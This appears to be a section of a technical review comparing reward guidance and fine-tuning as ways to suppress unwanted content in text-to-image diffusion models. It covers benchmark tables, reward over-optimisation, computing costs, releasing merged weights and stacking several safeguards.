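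CLIP scores show no general advantage for either approach. The guidance methods lowered the score by 0.5 (ASCG), 0.7 (T2S2) and 1.6 (Safe Text embedding Guidance) relative to the undefended generator in each study. The fine-tuning methods lowered it by 0.6 (safe self-distillation) and 1.2 (AlignGuard). The size of the drop seems to depend more on the specific method than on whether it uses guidance or fine-tuning.

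### Best-of-four against fine-tuned generators

Outside safety, Singhal and colleagues compared fine-tuned generators with best-of-four sampling and with Feynman-Kac steering of four images. The latter two methods used ImageReward to choose among the images, so the table omits its scores. The table reports GenEval, which measures how well images match their prompts, and HPS, a separate model of human preferences.

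| Generator | Method | GenEval | HPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | One image | 0.441 | 0.245 |
| | Fine-tuned with DDPO | 0.437 | 0.241 |
| | Best-of-four | 0.546 | 0.256 |
| | Feynman-Kac steering | 0.549 | 0.263 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | One image | 0.448 | 0.245 |
| | Fine-tuned with Diffusion-DPO | 0.467 | 0.255 |
| | Best-of-four | 0.524 | 0.265 |
| | Feynman-Kac steering | 0.546 | 0.263 |
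| SDXL | One image | 0.557 | 0.289 |
| | Fine-tuned with Diffusion-DPO | 0.581 | 0.296 |
| | Best-of-four | 0.635 | 0.296 |
| | Feynman-Kac steering | 0.649 | 0.302 |

Best-of-four sampling matched prompts better than the fine-tuned version of every generator. On HPS, it scored higher than fine-tuning on the two older generators and the same on SDXL. Most of the improvement came from choosing among four images, since Feynman-Kac steering added at most 0.022 to the GenEval score.

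The DDPO generator was trained on scores from LLaVA, a vision-language model, and the Diffusion-DPO generators on human preference pairs, so the comparison did not use a shared reward. The fine-tuned generators also made only one image per prompt. When Singhal and colleagues applied Feynman-Kac steering to the Diffusion-DPO generators, GenEval scores rose to 0.575 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.676 for SDXL. The fine-tuned generators then scored almost 0.03 higher than steered generators without fine-tuning, with both making four images per prompt.

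How much choosing among images reduces unwanted ones depends on how these are spread over the prompts. Without a defence, 51% of the images for AlignGuard's test prompts were inappropriate. If every prompt had a 51% chance of producing such an image, best-of-four with a perfect judge would reduce the rate to 0.51⁴, or about 7%, the same as with AlignGuard. But if half the prompts always produced an inappropriate image and the others never did, about half the chosen images would still be inappropriate. Real prompts lie between these extremes, and adversarial ones are closer to the second. Fine-tuning does not depend on the original generator producing an acceptable image within a few attempts.

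### Comparisons with a shared reward

A few studies outside safety give both approaches the same reward. *Test-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-Optimization* (Sunwoo Kim, Minkyu Kim and Dongmin Park, 2025) proposed DAS, which searches for high-reward images during sampling and leaves the generator unchanged. In the tests of DAV described earlier, DAS matched the fine-tuning method DRaFT on the shared reward and kept more variety. In the *HyperAlign* tests, the guidance method DyMO and the fine-tuning method DanceGRPO performed almost equally well, as the theory suggests they can. But raising an average quality score is easier than removing the last few unwanted images, so neither study shows which approach would suppress more.

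### A comparison with the same safety labels

None of the safety studies described here uses the same labels for reward guidance and fine-tuning, so their results don't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the information it received. AlignGuard was trained on thousands of image pairs, while the methods it was compared with learned from a few words. Kil and colleagues compared a classifier trained on 6,000 images with generators fine-tuned on text alone.

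A fair test would start with one generator and one set of images labelled as acceptable or unwanted. Researchers would train a reward model on these labels and use it for guidance, best-of-N and fine-tuning with reward gradients. They would also fine-tune the generator directly on the labels, using Diffusion-KTO for single images or Diffusion-DPO for pairs. Because the first three methods would share a reward model, differences in their results would come from the methods themselves. Comparing them with direct fine-tuning would show whether a separate reward model is needed.

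A first experiment could easily reuse the church watermarks from the 2023 tests by Yoon and colleagues. The generator in those tests takes no text, so any clean image can be paired with any watermarked one, and 30 images of each kind would give 900 pairs. Repeating the experiment with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 labels would show whether fine-tuning overtakes guidance as the data grows. A second experiment would need a current text-to-image generator and content that varies more than a watermark.

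Researchers would need to test each method at several strength settings to compare suppression at the same level of damage to ordinary images. They would also need to search for new adversarial prompts against each defended system, using the same computing budget for every attack. People who do not know which method made each image would judge the results, recording partial nudity and irrelevant images separately.

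The test would also have to be much larger than the 79 prompts of Ring-A-Bell. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between unwanted rates of 10% and 5%, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 430 independent images per method. Detecting the difference between 3% and 2% requires about 3,800. The test would also need several training runs for fine-tuning, because AlignGuard's erratic results with different amounts of data may be due to chance differences between runs.

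## Reward over-optimisation in both approaches

A reward model only approximates human judgement, so a method can raise the reward without improving the images. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation or reward hacking. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) defines a reward as hackable if a generator that maximises it can do worse by the true standard than the original generator. When the goal is suppression, over-optimisation means that the classifier accepts more images in which people still see the unwanted content.

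### How the score and the image come apart

Many tiny changes to an image can add up to a large change in a classifier's score. A 512 × 512 colour image has 786,432 pixel values. Suppose changing any one of them by a single brightness level moves the classifier's internal score z by 0.00002. Changing all of them in the favourable direction adds 15.7 to z, which raises r from 0.1% to more than 99.9%. A person would see practically the same picture. The gradient gives the favourable direction for every pixel value, so a sampler that follows it can make these changes by accident. Gradients that lower the loss in this way are called adversarial gradients.

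Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, observed reward over-optimisation when they used an ordinary image classifier to steer a generator towards an "indigo bird". In one failed attempt, the classifier's loss became low even though the image was wrong. They also followed classifier gradients alone for 1,000 steps, starting from random backgrounds. A classifier trained on noisy images produced recognisable birds, but the ordinary classifier did not.

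Even a highly accurate classifier can be over-optimised. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) cites a proof that a classifier's gradients can change arbitrarily without affecting its accuracy or loss.

Early in sampling, the classifier also receives images unlike its training data. The classifier in *GradCheck* (2024) correctly classified 99.2% of clean images but only 26.65% of noisy ones. Giving the classifier an estimate of the clean image helps, but early estimates are blurry averages. Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025) found in *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* that these estimates restored much of the accuracy, but the gradients still changed more abruptly between steps than those of a classifier trained on noisy images.

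The paper then steers a face generator towards women. The classifier used for steering labelled over 99% of the 1,024 results as female, but this does not show how many people would agree with it. The paper describes the male faces as only "slightly altered" towards what the classifier treats as female features. The images did move closer to real photographs of women, as FID against those photographs fell by 7.5 points.

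Over-suppression is a different failure from reward over-optimisation. If a prompt asks for a woman on a beach and the method returns an empty landscape, the image no longer matches the prompt, but a nudity classifier correctly rates it as safe. A more accurate classifier would give the same rating, so irrelevant images can improve benchmark scores. The reward has been over-optimised if the woman is still nude and the classifier wrongly gives the image a higher score because of a faint texture.

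### Detecting and limiting drift with MIRA

*MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) studied over-optimisation in direct noise optimisation (DNO). DNO generates an image, calculates how its reward depends on the random noise used in sampling, and adjusts the noise to raise the reward, without changing the generator's weights. In the paper's tests, it did this 50 times per image. When the prompt asked for a fly and the reward was an aesthetic score, DNO produced a high-scoring image with no fly in it. With a reward for darkness, it produced an almost black image without the white cat in the prompt.

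The darkness example is closer to over-suppression, because the reward correctly measured how dark the image was. The aesthetic score comes from a trained network, so it is a better comparison for a safety classifier.

DNO already limits changes to the noise, but a small change in noise can produce a very different image. MIRA therefore tries to limit changes to the distribution of images:

1. Generate an image from the original noise z_0 and record S_0 = Σ σ_t² · ‖s(x_t)‖², where s is the score at each step and σ_t² is that step's variance.
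2. Generate an image from the current noise z, then calculate its reward r and the corresponding sum S.
3. Calculate the loss −r + β · (S_0 − S), where β sets the strength of the penalty.
4. Adjust z to lower the loss and return to step 2.

Zhai and colleagues derive S_0 − S as an approximate upper bound on the KL divergence between the new and original image distributions. Unlike a true KL divergence, it can be negative, and very different images can have the same S. A value near zero therefore does not prove that an image has stayed close to the original distribution.

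This quantity reportedly grew with DNO and stayed near zero with MIRA, but MIRA's loss directly penalises it. CMMD, another measure of the distance between sets of images, provided a more independent check. Compared with 900 images from the original generator, CMMD was 0.281 for DNO and 0.063 for MIRA.

The table shows results on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 45 animal prompts. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred a method's image to the original generator's.

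| Method | Aesthetic score | CLIP score | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 5.37 | not reported | – |
| Diffusion-DPO | 5.93 | 25.34 | 48.9% |
| D3PO | 6.03 | 23.30 | 53.3% |
| DNO | 9.04 | 22.96 | 42.2% |
| MIRA | 5.65 | 25.96 | 60.0% |

DNO had by far the highest reward, yet GPT-4o chose its images less than half the time. With 45 prompts, MIRA's 60% win rate is only 27 wins, which could be due to chance. GPT-4o was also instructed to avoid images that looked oversaturated or unnatural, both typical signs of over-optimisation.

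Stronger evidence comes from a study in which 100 volunteers preferred MIRA to DNO in 80.3% of comparisons on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but only 55.8% on SDXL. MIRA's aesthetic gain was less than a tenth of DNO's, so the volunteers may have preferred it partly because it optimised less. When Zhai and colleagues gave MIRA and the search method DAS equal time, GPT-4o picked MIRA's images in only 37.8% of aesthetic comparisons.

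A method can reach a high reward without over-optimising. *Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation* (Kim, Gouk and Hospedales, 2025) adjusts the encoded empty prompt used in classifier-free guidance and penalises departures from the original generator. With PickScore as the reward, this method raised PickScore from 0.218 to 0.315 and the aesthetic score, which was not the target, from 5.23 to 5.43. DNO, which changes the noise, reached a PickScore of only 0.289, and its aesthetic score fell to 5.08. Changing the text embedding is probably less likely to produce meaningless pixel patterns.

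### Fine-tuning towards a few high-scoring images

Fine-tuning can exploit the same errors in a reward model, and the resulting weights affect every later image. Fine-tuning can also reduce variety. *DiverseGRPO* (2025) explains that GRPO normally scores each image separately, so it doesn't penalise a model for repeating a successful image. Without another constraint, the kind of image with the highest average reward eventually replaces the others.

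A KL penalty slows over-optimisation. Suppose the original model produces two kinds of image equally often, with rewards of 0.90 and 0.92. Under the ideal fine-tuned distribution, the higher-scoring kind makes up 55% of these images when the penalty weight β is 0.1, and 88% when β is 0.01. The 0.02 gap in reward might reflect a difference too small for a person to notice, or an error in the reward model.

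He et al. measured the effect by training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 2,000 steps to raise its GenEval score, using HPSv3, a model of human preferences, as a separate check. They also measured diversity as the average difference between image features, where higher is better.

| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GRPO | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
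| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| GRPO without that division, with a KL penalty | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

GRPO nearly solved the training task, but diversity fell by 29% and the images became noisy, with blurred backgrounds. Removing the division by the standard deviation helped only slightly. The KL penalty preserved quality and diversity but lowered the GenEval score.

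GARDO applies the penalty only to the roughly 10% of images whose rewards look suspicious. To find them, it compares an image's rank under the training reward with its average rank under two other reward models. If an image scores higher than 95% of its batch on the training reward but only 20% and 30% on the others, its uncertainty is 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70. GARDO also gives extra credit to good images that differ from the rest of their group. It periodically replaces the reference generator with the current one, so the penalty does not limit the total distance from the original generator.

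Safety training does not always reduce variety, as AlignGuard's results on Stable Diffusion 1.5 showed.

### Remedies and their evidence on suppression

The most direct evidence on suppression is for ensembles. Yoon and colleagues' ensemble left fewer unwanted images, as counted by people, than a single classifier did. In fine-tuning, combining rewards has helped with quality tasks. Chen, Hu and colleagues trained FLUX with a single preference reward, and the model's coverage of artistic styles fell from 0.179 to 0.044 (*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Adding CLIP as a second reward brought coverage back to 0.133, but the preference score rose less.

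Their remedy corrects a reward model's bias towards glossy images. They noticed that adding "realistic" to the prompt lowered a glossy image's score, so they learned a similar shift in the reward model's text vector and kept it fixed during fine-tuning. Style coverage rose to 0.253, which was higher than the original generator's. They did not test the method on unwanted content.

Classifiers trained on noisy images resist small patterns because the training noise hides them. Shen and colleagues prove that if the loss lies between 0 and 1, averaging it over the noise limits its slope to 0.8/√(1 − α_t). This limit rises from about 0.8 when α_t is 0.01 to 8 when α_t is 0.99, so the protection weakens as the image becomes clean. In Yoon and colleagues' tests, noise-trained classifiers suppressed crossed sevens and faces but not broken bedrooms.

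Ordinary classifiers can also give steadier gradients if the gradients are averaged. Shen and colleagues average the gradient over randomly shifted, resized, recoloured or partly covered copies of the clean estimate. Vaeth and colleagues average over time, combining 99% of the previous average with 1% of the new gradient. On small face images, averaging over time gave a better FID for the target class than a noise-trained classifier did. These experiments tested prompt matching and image classes, not the removal of unwanted content.

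Most of the evidence for divergence penalties comes from experiments with quality rewards. In *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026), an adaptive KL penalty reduced the white backgrounds that another fine-tuning method had learned to produce, and rewards stayed high. AlignGuard and the method of Han and Lee also discourage large departures from the original generator, but their suppression results do not isolate the effect of this constraint.

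A penalty is also less suitable when the original generator usually produces unwanted images. MIRA keeps its output close to what the original noise would have produced, which for an adversarial prompt may be the image the operator wants to remove. A penalty cannot correct a classifier that gives high scores to ordinary unwanted images, such as the first-round face classifier of Yoon and colleagues.

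Early stopping limits the damage but may not prevent it. In a test with an aesthetic reward, Lee and colleagues compared DAV with DDPO and DRaFT, using the last checkpoint before over-optimisation for the latter two. Both fine-tuned models had already lost variety and scored far lower on ImageReward. In suppression, an operator would need a separate measure to decide when to stop, because the training reward can keep rising after over-optimisation begins.

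A separate judge can provide that measure, and safety studies already use detectors, vision-language models and people as judges. But the judge must be able to detect the damage. *GDRO* (2026) used a separate model to judge generators trained on GenEval and found that the judge's prompt-match score rose as over-optimisation got worse. The prompts described only objects and their attributes, so the score did not reflect the loss of other details. The paper therefore used only the judge's coherence and style scores for its correction. Two CLIP models may also share errors, so human labels remain the strongest check on suppression.

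### Noticing and undoing the error

Over-optimisation is easier to undo with guidance than with fine-tuning because guidance leaves the generator unchanged. An operator can lower the guidance weight or replace the reward model, and the next image will use the new setting.

Fine-tuning can also be reversible if the operator has kept the original generator. Manujith and colleagues tested this by mixing the denoising steps of three over-optimised versions of SDXL with those of the original. This brought the images closer to those of a well-regularised version, and the most over-optimised version improved the most. They measured the change with FID because the damage appeared mainly in colour and contrast. When fine-tuning is used for suppression, moving back towards the original could also restore unwanted content.

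It is less clear which approach makes the error easier to notice. An operator using guidance can turn it off, generate an image from the same prompt and noise, and see what changed. Fine-tuning allows the same comparison if the original generator is available. Its errors may recur across many outputs, so a test batch can reveal them before release. Chen and colleagues found nearly identical faces even when prompts asked for different ones. A user who sees only one image would miss that loss of variety. If a guidance error affects only a few prompts, a test batch may not include them. None of these studies measured how reliably people detect either kind of error.

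## Computing cost, access to the weights and combined use

Guidance uses extra computation for every image, while fine-tuning uses it only during training. Which method uses less computation overall depends on how many images the generator makes before the operator has to retrain it.

### Training time and time per image

If training takes H GPU-hours and guidance adds s seconds per image, fine-tuning becomes cheaper after

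N = 3,600 · H / s

images. Liu and colleagues needed about 2 GPU-hours to train each AlignGuard LoRA on Stable Diffusion and about 18 on SDXL. Seven LoRAs therefore take about 14 GPU-hours or 126. If guidance adds 5 seconds per image, fine-tuning recovers its training time after about 10,000 images on Stable Diffusion and 91,000 on SDXL.

The table replaces the assumed 5 seconds with measured overheads for versions 1.4 and 1.5 of Stable Diffusion.

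| Guidance method | Extra seconds per image | Images needed to recover 14 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed overhead | 5 | 10,100 |
| Safe Text embedding Guidance, fastest setting | 2.0 | 24,900 |
| Safe Text embedding Guidance, slowest setting | 8.8 | 5,800 |
| CLIP word list (Tan and colleagues) | 2.7 | 18,700 |
| Question to a vision-language model (Tan and colleagues) | 6.3 | 8,000 |
| DAS | 22 | 2,300 |
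| FreeDoM | 117 | 430 |
| DyMO | 159 | 320 |

The two suppression methods (the four rows below the assumed overhead) break even at between 5,800 and 24,900 images, so 5 seconds is a reasonable assumption for them. Xie and colleagues measured the last three methods with an image-quality reward. In their tests, the original generator and the fine-tuned ones all took 3 seconds per image.

These figures are rough because the studies used different GPUs. Xie and colleagues used H100s, which are faster than the Nvidia 5880 Ada that Liu and colleagues used. AlignGuard would probably train faster on an H100, so its break-even point against those three methods would come even sooner.

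Jeon and Kim report that SDXL took 40 seconds to generate an image with DPS, but not how long it took without guidance. Their timings therefore give only a lower limit on how many images must be generated before fine-tuning saves computing time overall. Even if guidance accounted for all 40 seconds, it would take about 11,300 images to make up for 126 GPU-hours of fine-tuning.

The calculation also leaves out the time needed to generate the training data. AlignGuard's 15,690 training pairs contain 31,380 images, which would take about 26 GPU-hours to generate at 3 seconds each, nearly twice as long as training the LoRAs. Including this time raises the break-even point on Stable Diffusion from 10,100 images to about 28,900 at 5 seconds per image.

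*HyperAlign*, the hypernetwork method of Xie and colleagues, makes up for its training time much sooner when it replaces a slow guidance method. Training it on FLUX.1 took 12 GPU-hours. Its slowest version then took 20 seconds per image, compared with 300 for DyMO, so the time saved would equal the training time after about 154 images.

All these comparisons assume that the methods work equally well, but on FLUX.1 they did not. FreeDoM and DyMO took 16 and 20 times as long as the original generator, yet scored lower on HPSv2, the reward they were meant to raise (0.297 and 0.300, compared with 0.307). Fine-tuning with DanceGRPO raised the score to 0.353 with no extra time per image, but fine-tuning with SRPO lowered it to 0.292.

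### When the overhead is small

Guidance adds fewer seconds per image when the generator needs only a few steps, but the relative slowdown is not always smaller. On the smaller FLUX.2-klein model, which uses four steps, DPS added 2.1 seconds per image and RadAG added 1.3. Generation with DPS still took 4.5 times as long as without guidance. At a million images a day, an extra 2.1 seconds per image would require about 25 more GPUs running around the clock.

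Absolute computing times are much longer for video. Jeon and Kim steered a video generator to make the last frame match the first. Generating a video took 374 seconds without guidance, 561 with RadAG and 1,911 with Frame Guidance, which backpropagates through the whole generator up to seven times per step.

An operator can reduce the average overhead by guiding only the images that fail a check, as Sakurai and colleagues do in T2S2. If guidance takes 5 seconds but only one prompt in a hundred triggers it, the average overhead is 0.05 seconds per image. At that rate, 14 GPU-hours of fine-tuning would save computing time only after about a million images. The saving from selective guidance disappears if many users send adversarial prompts.

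### Changing the rule

With guidance, adding a rule requires only editing a word list or training a new classifier, which may need just tens or hundreds of labels. A classifier that scores ordinary images can also work with a new generator, although the operator must retune the guidance weight and check the image quality. A classifier trained on noisy latents is harder to reuse, because another generator may use different latents or add noise differently.

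To add a category to AlignGuard, the operator has to write new prompts, generate new image pairs, train a LoRA on them and merge all the LoRAs again. A category of average size would need about 2,240 pairs. On Stable Diffusion, generating the images would take about 3.7 GPU-hours and training the LoRA another 2. The same prompts could be used for several generators, but the published method generates the images with the model it is about to fine-tune. Liu and colleagues trained separate LoRAs for Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL.

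The break-even count restarts with each training run. If a company retrained all seven SDXL LoRAs every month, it would need to generate more than 91,000 images a month to recover the training time at 5 seconds per image. A service generating a million images a day would reach that number in just over two hours. For a large service, the main advantage of guidance is therefore that it can respond faster when rules change. Training the seven SDXL LoRAs in parallel on seven GPUs would still take 18 hours, plus the time to prepare the data.

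Both approaches need retesting after a change, and this can require more labels than training a classifier, as it did for Yoon and colleagues.

### Who controls the sampler

A company that hosts a model also controls the sampler. Users send prompts and receive images, so they can look for prompts that defeat the guidance but cannot switch it off.

Once a company releases the weights, users run the sampler themselves and can leave out guidance or a filter. Fine-tuning does not depend on the user's cooperation, because the correction is part of the generator's weights.

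How the company releases the correction matters too. If it publishes the original weights W and a separate LoRA, users can simply leave out the LoRA. Liu and colleagues recommend adding the LoRA's change ΔW to the weights before release and publishing only the result:

W′ = W + ΔW

Users can run the merged generator with their existing software. But merging offers little protection if the original weights are public, because anyone who wants the removed content can use the original model. This is the case for the Stable Diffusion models in the AlignGuard tests.

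Liu and colleagues expect merging to make the fine-tuning hard to reverse without more training. They did not measure how much training reversing it would take, and their adversarial tests changed only the prompts. Later training can bring removed content back, so merging does not make the removal permanent. The company also cannot update copies that users have already downloaded.

An operator can also use guidance while hosting a model, then use policy distillation to put the correction into the weights before releasing them. Later training could still remove the correction.

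Providers now have a legal reason to add safeguards. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has applied to systems that generate non-consensual intimate content or child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Kitson (2026) reports in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that providers may not place a system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against creating such material, and gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky (2026) in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.

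### Several safeguards during sampling

The most direct evidence for combining safeguards comes from methods that all act during sampling. *Decoupled Safety Control* added its controller to Safe Latent Diffusion and SAFREE and tested them on prompts from seven categories of unsafe content. The table shows the inappropriate probability averaged over these categories.

| Safeguards on Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Inappropriate probability | CLIP score |
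|---|---|---|
| None | 22.3% | 29.81 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 17.0% | 29.65 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion + controller | 13.1% | 29.02 |
| SAFREE | 15.3% | 28.91 |
| SAFREE + controller | 8.8% | 28.38 |

Adding the controller to either safeguard reduced unsafe content in every category but also made images match their prompts slightly less well. The size of the improvement depends on which method is added, since the Safe Denoiser of Kim and colleagues improved SAFREE only slightly on the same benchmark.

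Combining SAFREE with the controller also worked on Stable Diffusion 3. On Ring-A-Bell prompts, adding the controller to SAFREE lowered the attack success rate from 27.8% to 3.8%. On everyday captions, FID improved from 22.99 to 17.54, while the CLIP score fell from 31.24 to 30.82.

Adding a second safeguard can take little time. Safety-Guided Flow, an alternative to the controller, added 0.24 seconds per image to SAFREE, and the controller added less. Reward guidance usually adds more time because it has to compute a gradient. When Kil and colleagues added their classifier guidance to SAFREE, the combination suppressed unwanted outputs better on all three adversarial sets but changed everyday images more.

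### Guidance on a fine-tuned generator

Uehara and colleagues argue that guidance can further improve a fine-tuned model, especially when the reward is accurate. Fine-tuning has to turn the reward into training data, which may lose information, while guidance uses the reward directly.

Experiments with quality rewards support combining guidance with fine-tuning. Singhal and colleagues improved prompt matching by applying Feynman-Kac steering to generators fine-tuned with Diffusion-DPO, and searching with the fine-tuned DAV generator raised its aesthetic score. Neither experiment measured suppression, and the safety studies compared guidance with fine-tuned generators but did not combine the two.

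Combining fine-tuning with guidance probably works better with a different reward model for each. If fine-tuning has already reached p · r, ideal guidance with the same r would sample from p · r², but so would ideal guidance of the original generator with a higher weight. An unwanted image that r wrongly scores near 1 would pass both stages. A second reward model helps with such images if it makes different mistakes.

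### A final filter

A filter is more useful after another safeguard has removed most of the unwanted images. Suppose a filter lets through 10% of unwanted images and discards 5% of acceptable ones. The table shows how this filter would perform at the rates of inappropriate images that Liu and colleagues measured on their test prompts.

| Generator | Unwanted before the filter | Unwanted after the filter | Images generated per image delivered |
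|---|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 51% | 9.9% | 1.9 |
| AlignGuard | 7% | 0.8% | 1.1 |

These results are optimistic because they assume that the filter detects the remaining unwanted images as well as it detects the others. Images that get past the first safeguard may be harder to recognise, particularly if the same classifier guides and filters them. Yoon and colleagues tested their filters only on unguided images, so their results do not show how large this effect is. Using a separately trained classifier for the filter would reduce the risk.

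A hosted service can also refuse a request after a limited number of retries, which prevents a user from repeating an adversarial prompt until an unwanted image passes.

### Which approach suits which situation

These recommendations follow from the costs and from who controls the sampler. No study has tested the full combination suggested for a hosted service.

| Situation | Approach | Reason |
|---|---|---|
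| Hosted service with many users | Fine-tuned generator, guidance when a check fails, and a separate final filter | The company can keep every safeguard active, and most images need no guidance |
| Released weights | Fine-tuning merged into the weights before their first release | Users can leave out guidance, filters and separate LoRAs |
| Rare defect, such as a watermark | Final filter, with guidance if the filter misses too many | The filter discards few images, and collecting enough examples for fine-tuning takes longer |
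| Frequently changing rule | Guidance with a small classifier or a word list | The operator can change the rule without retraining the generator |
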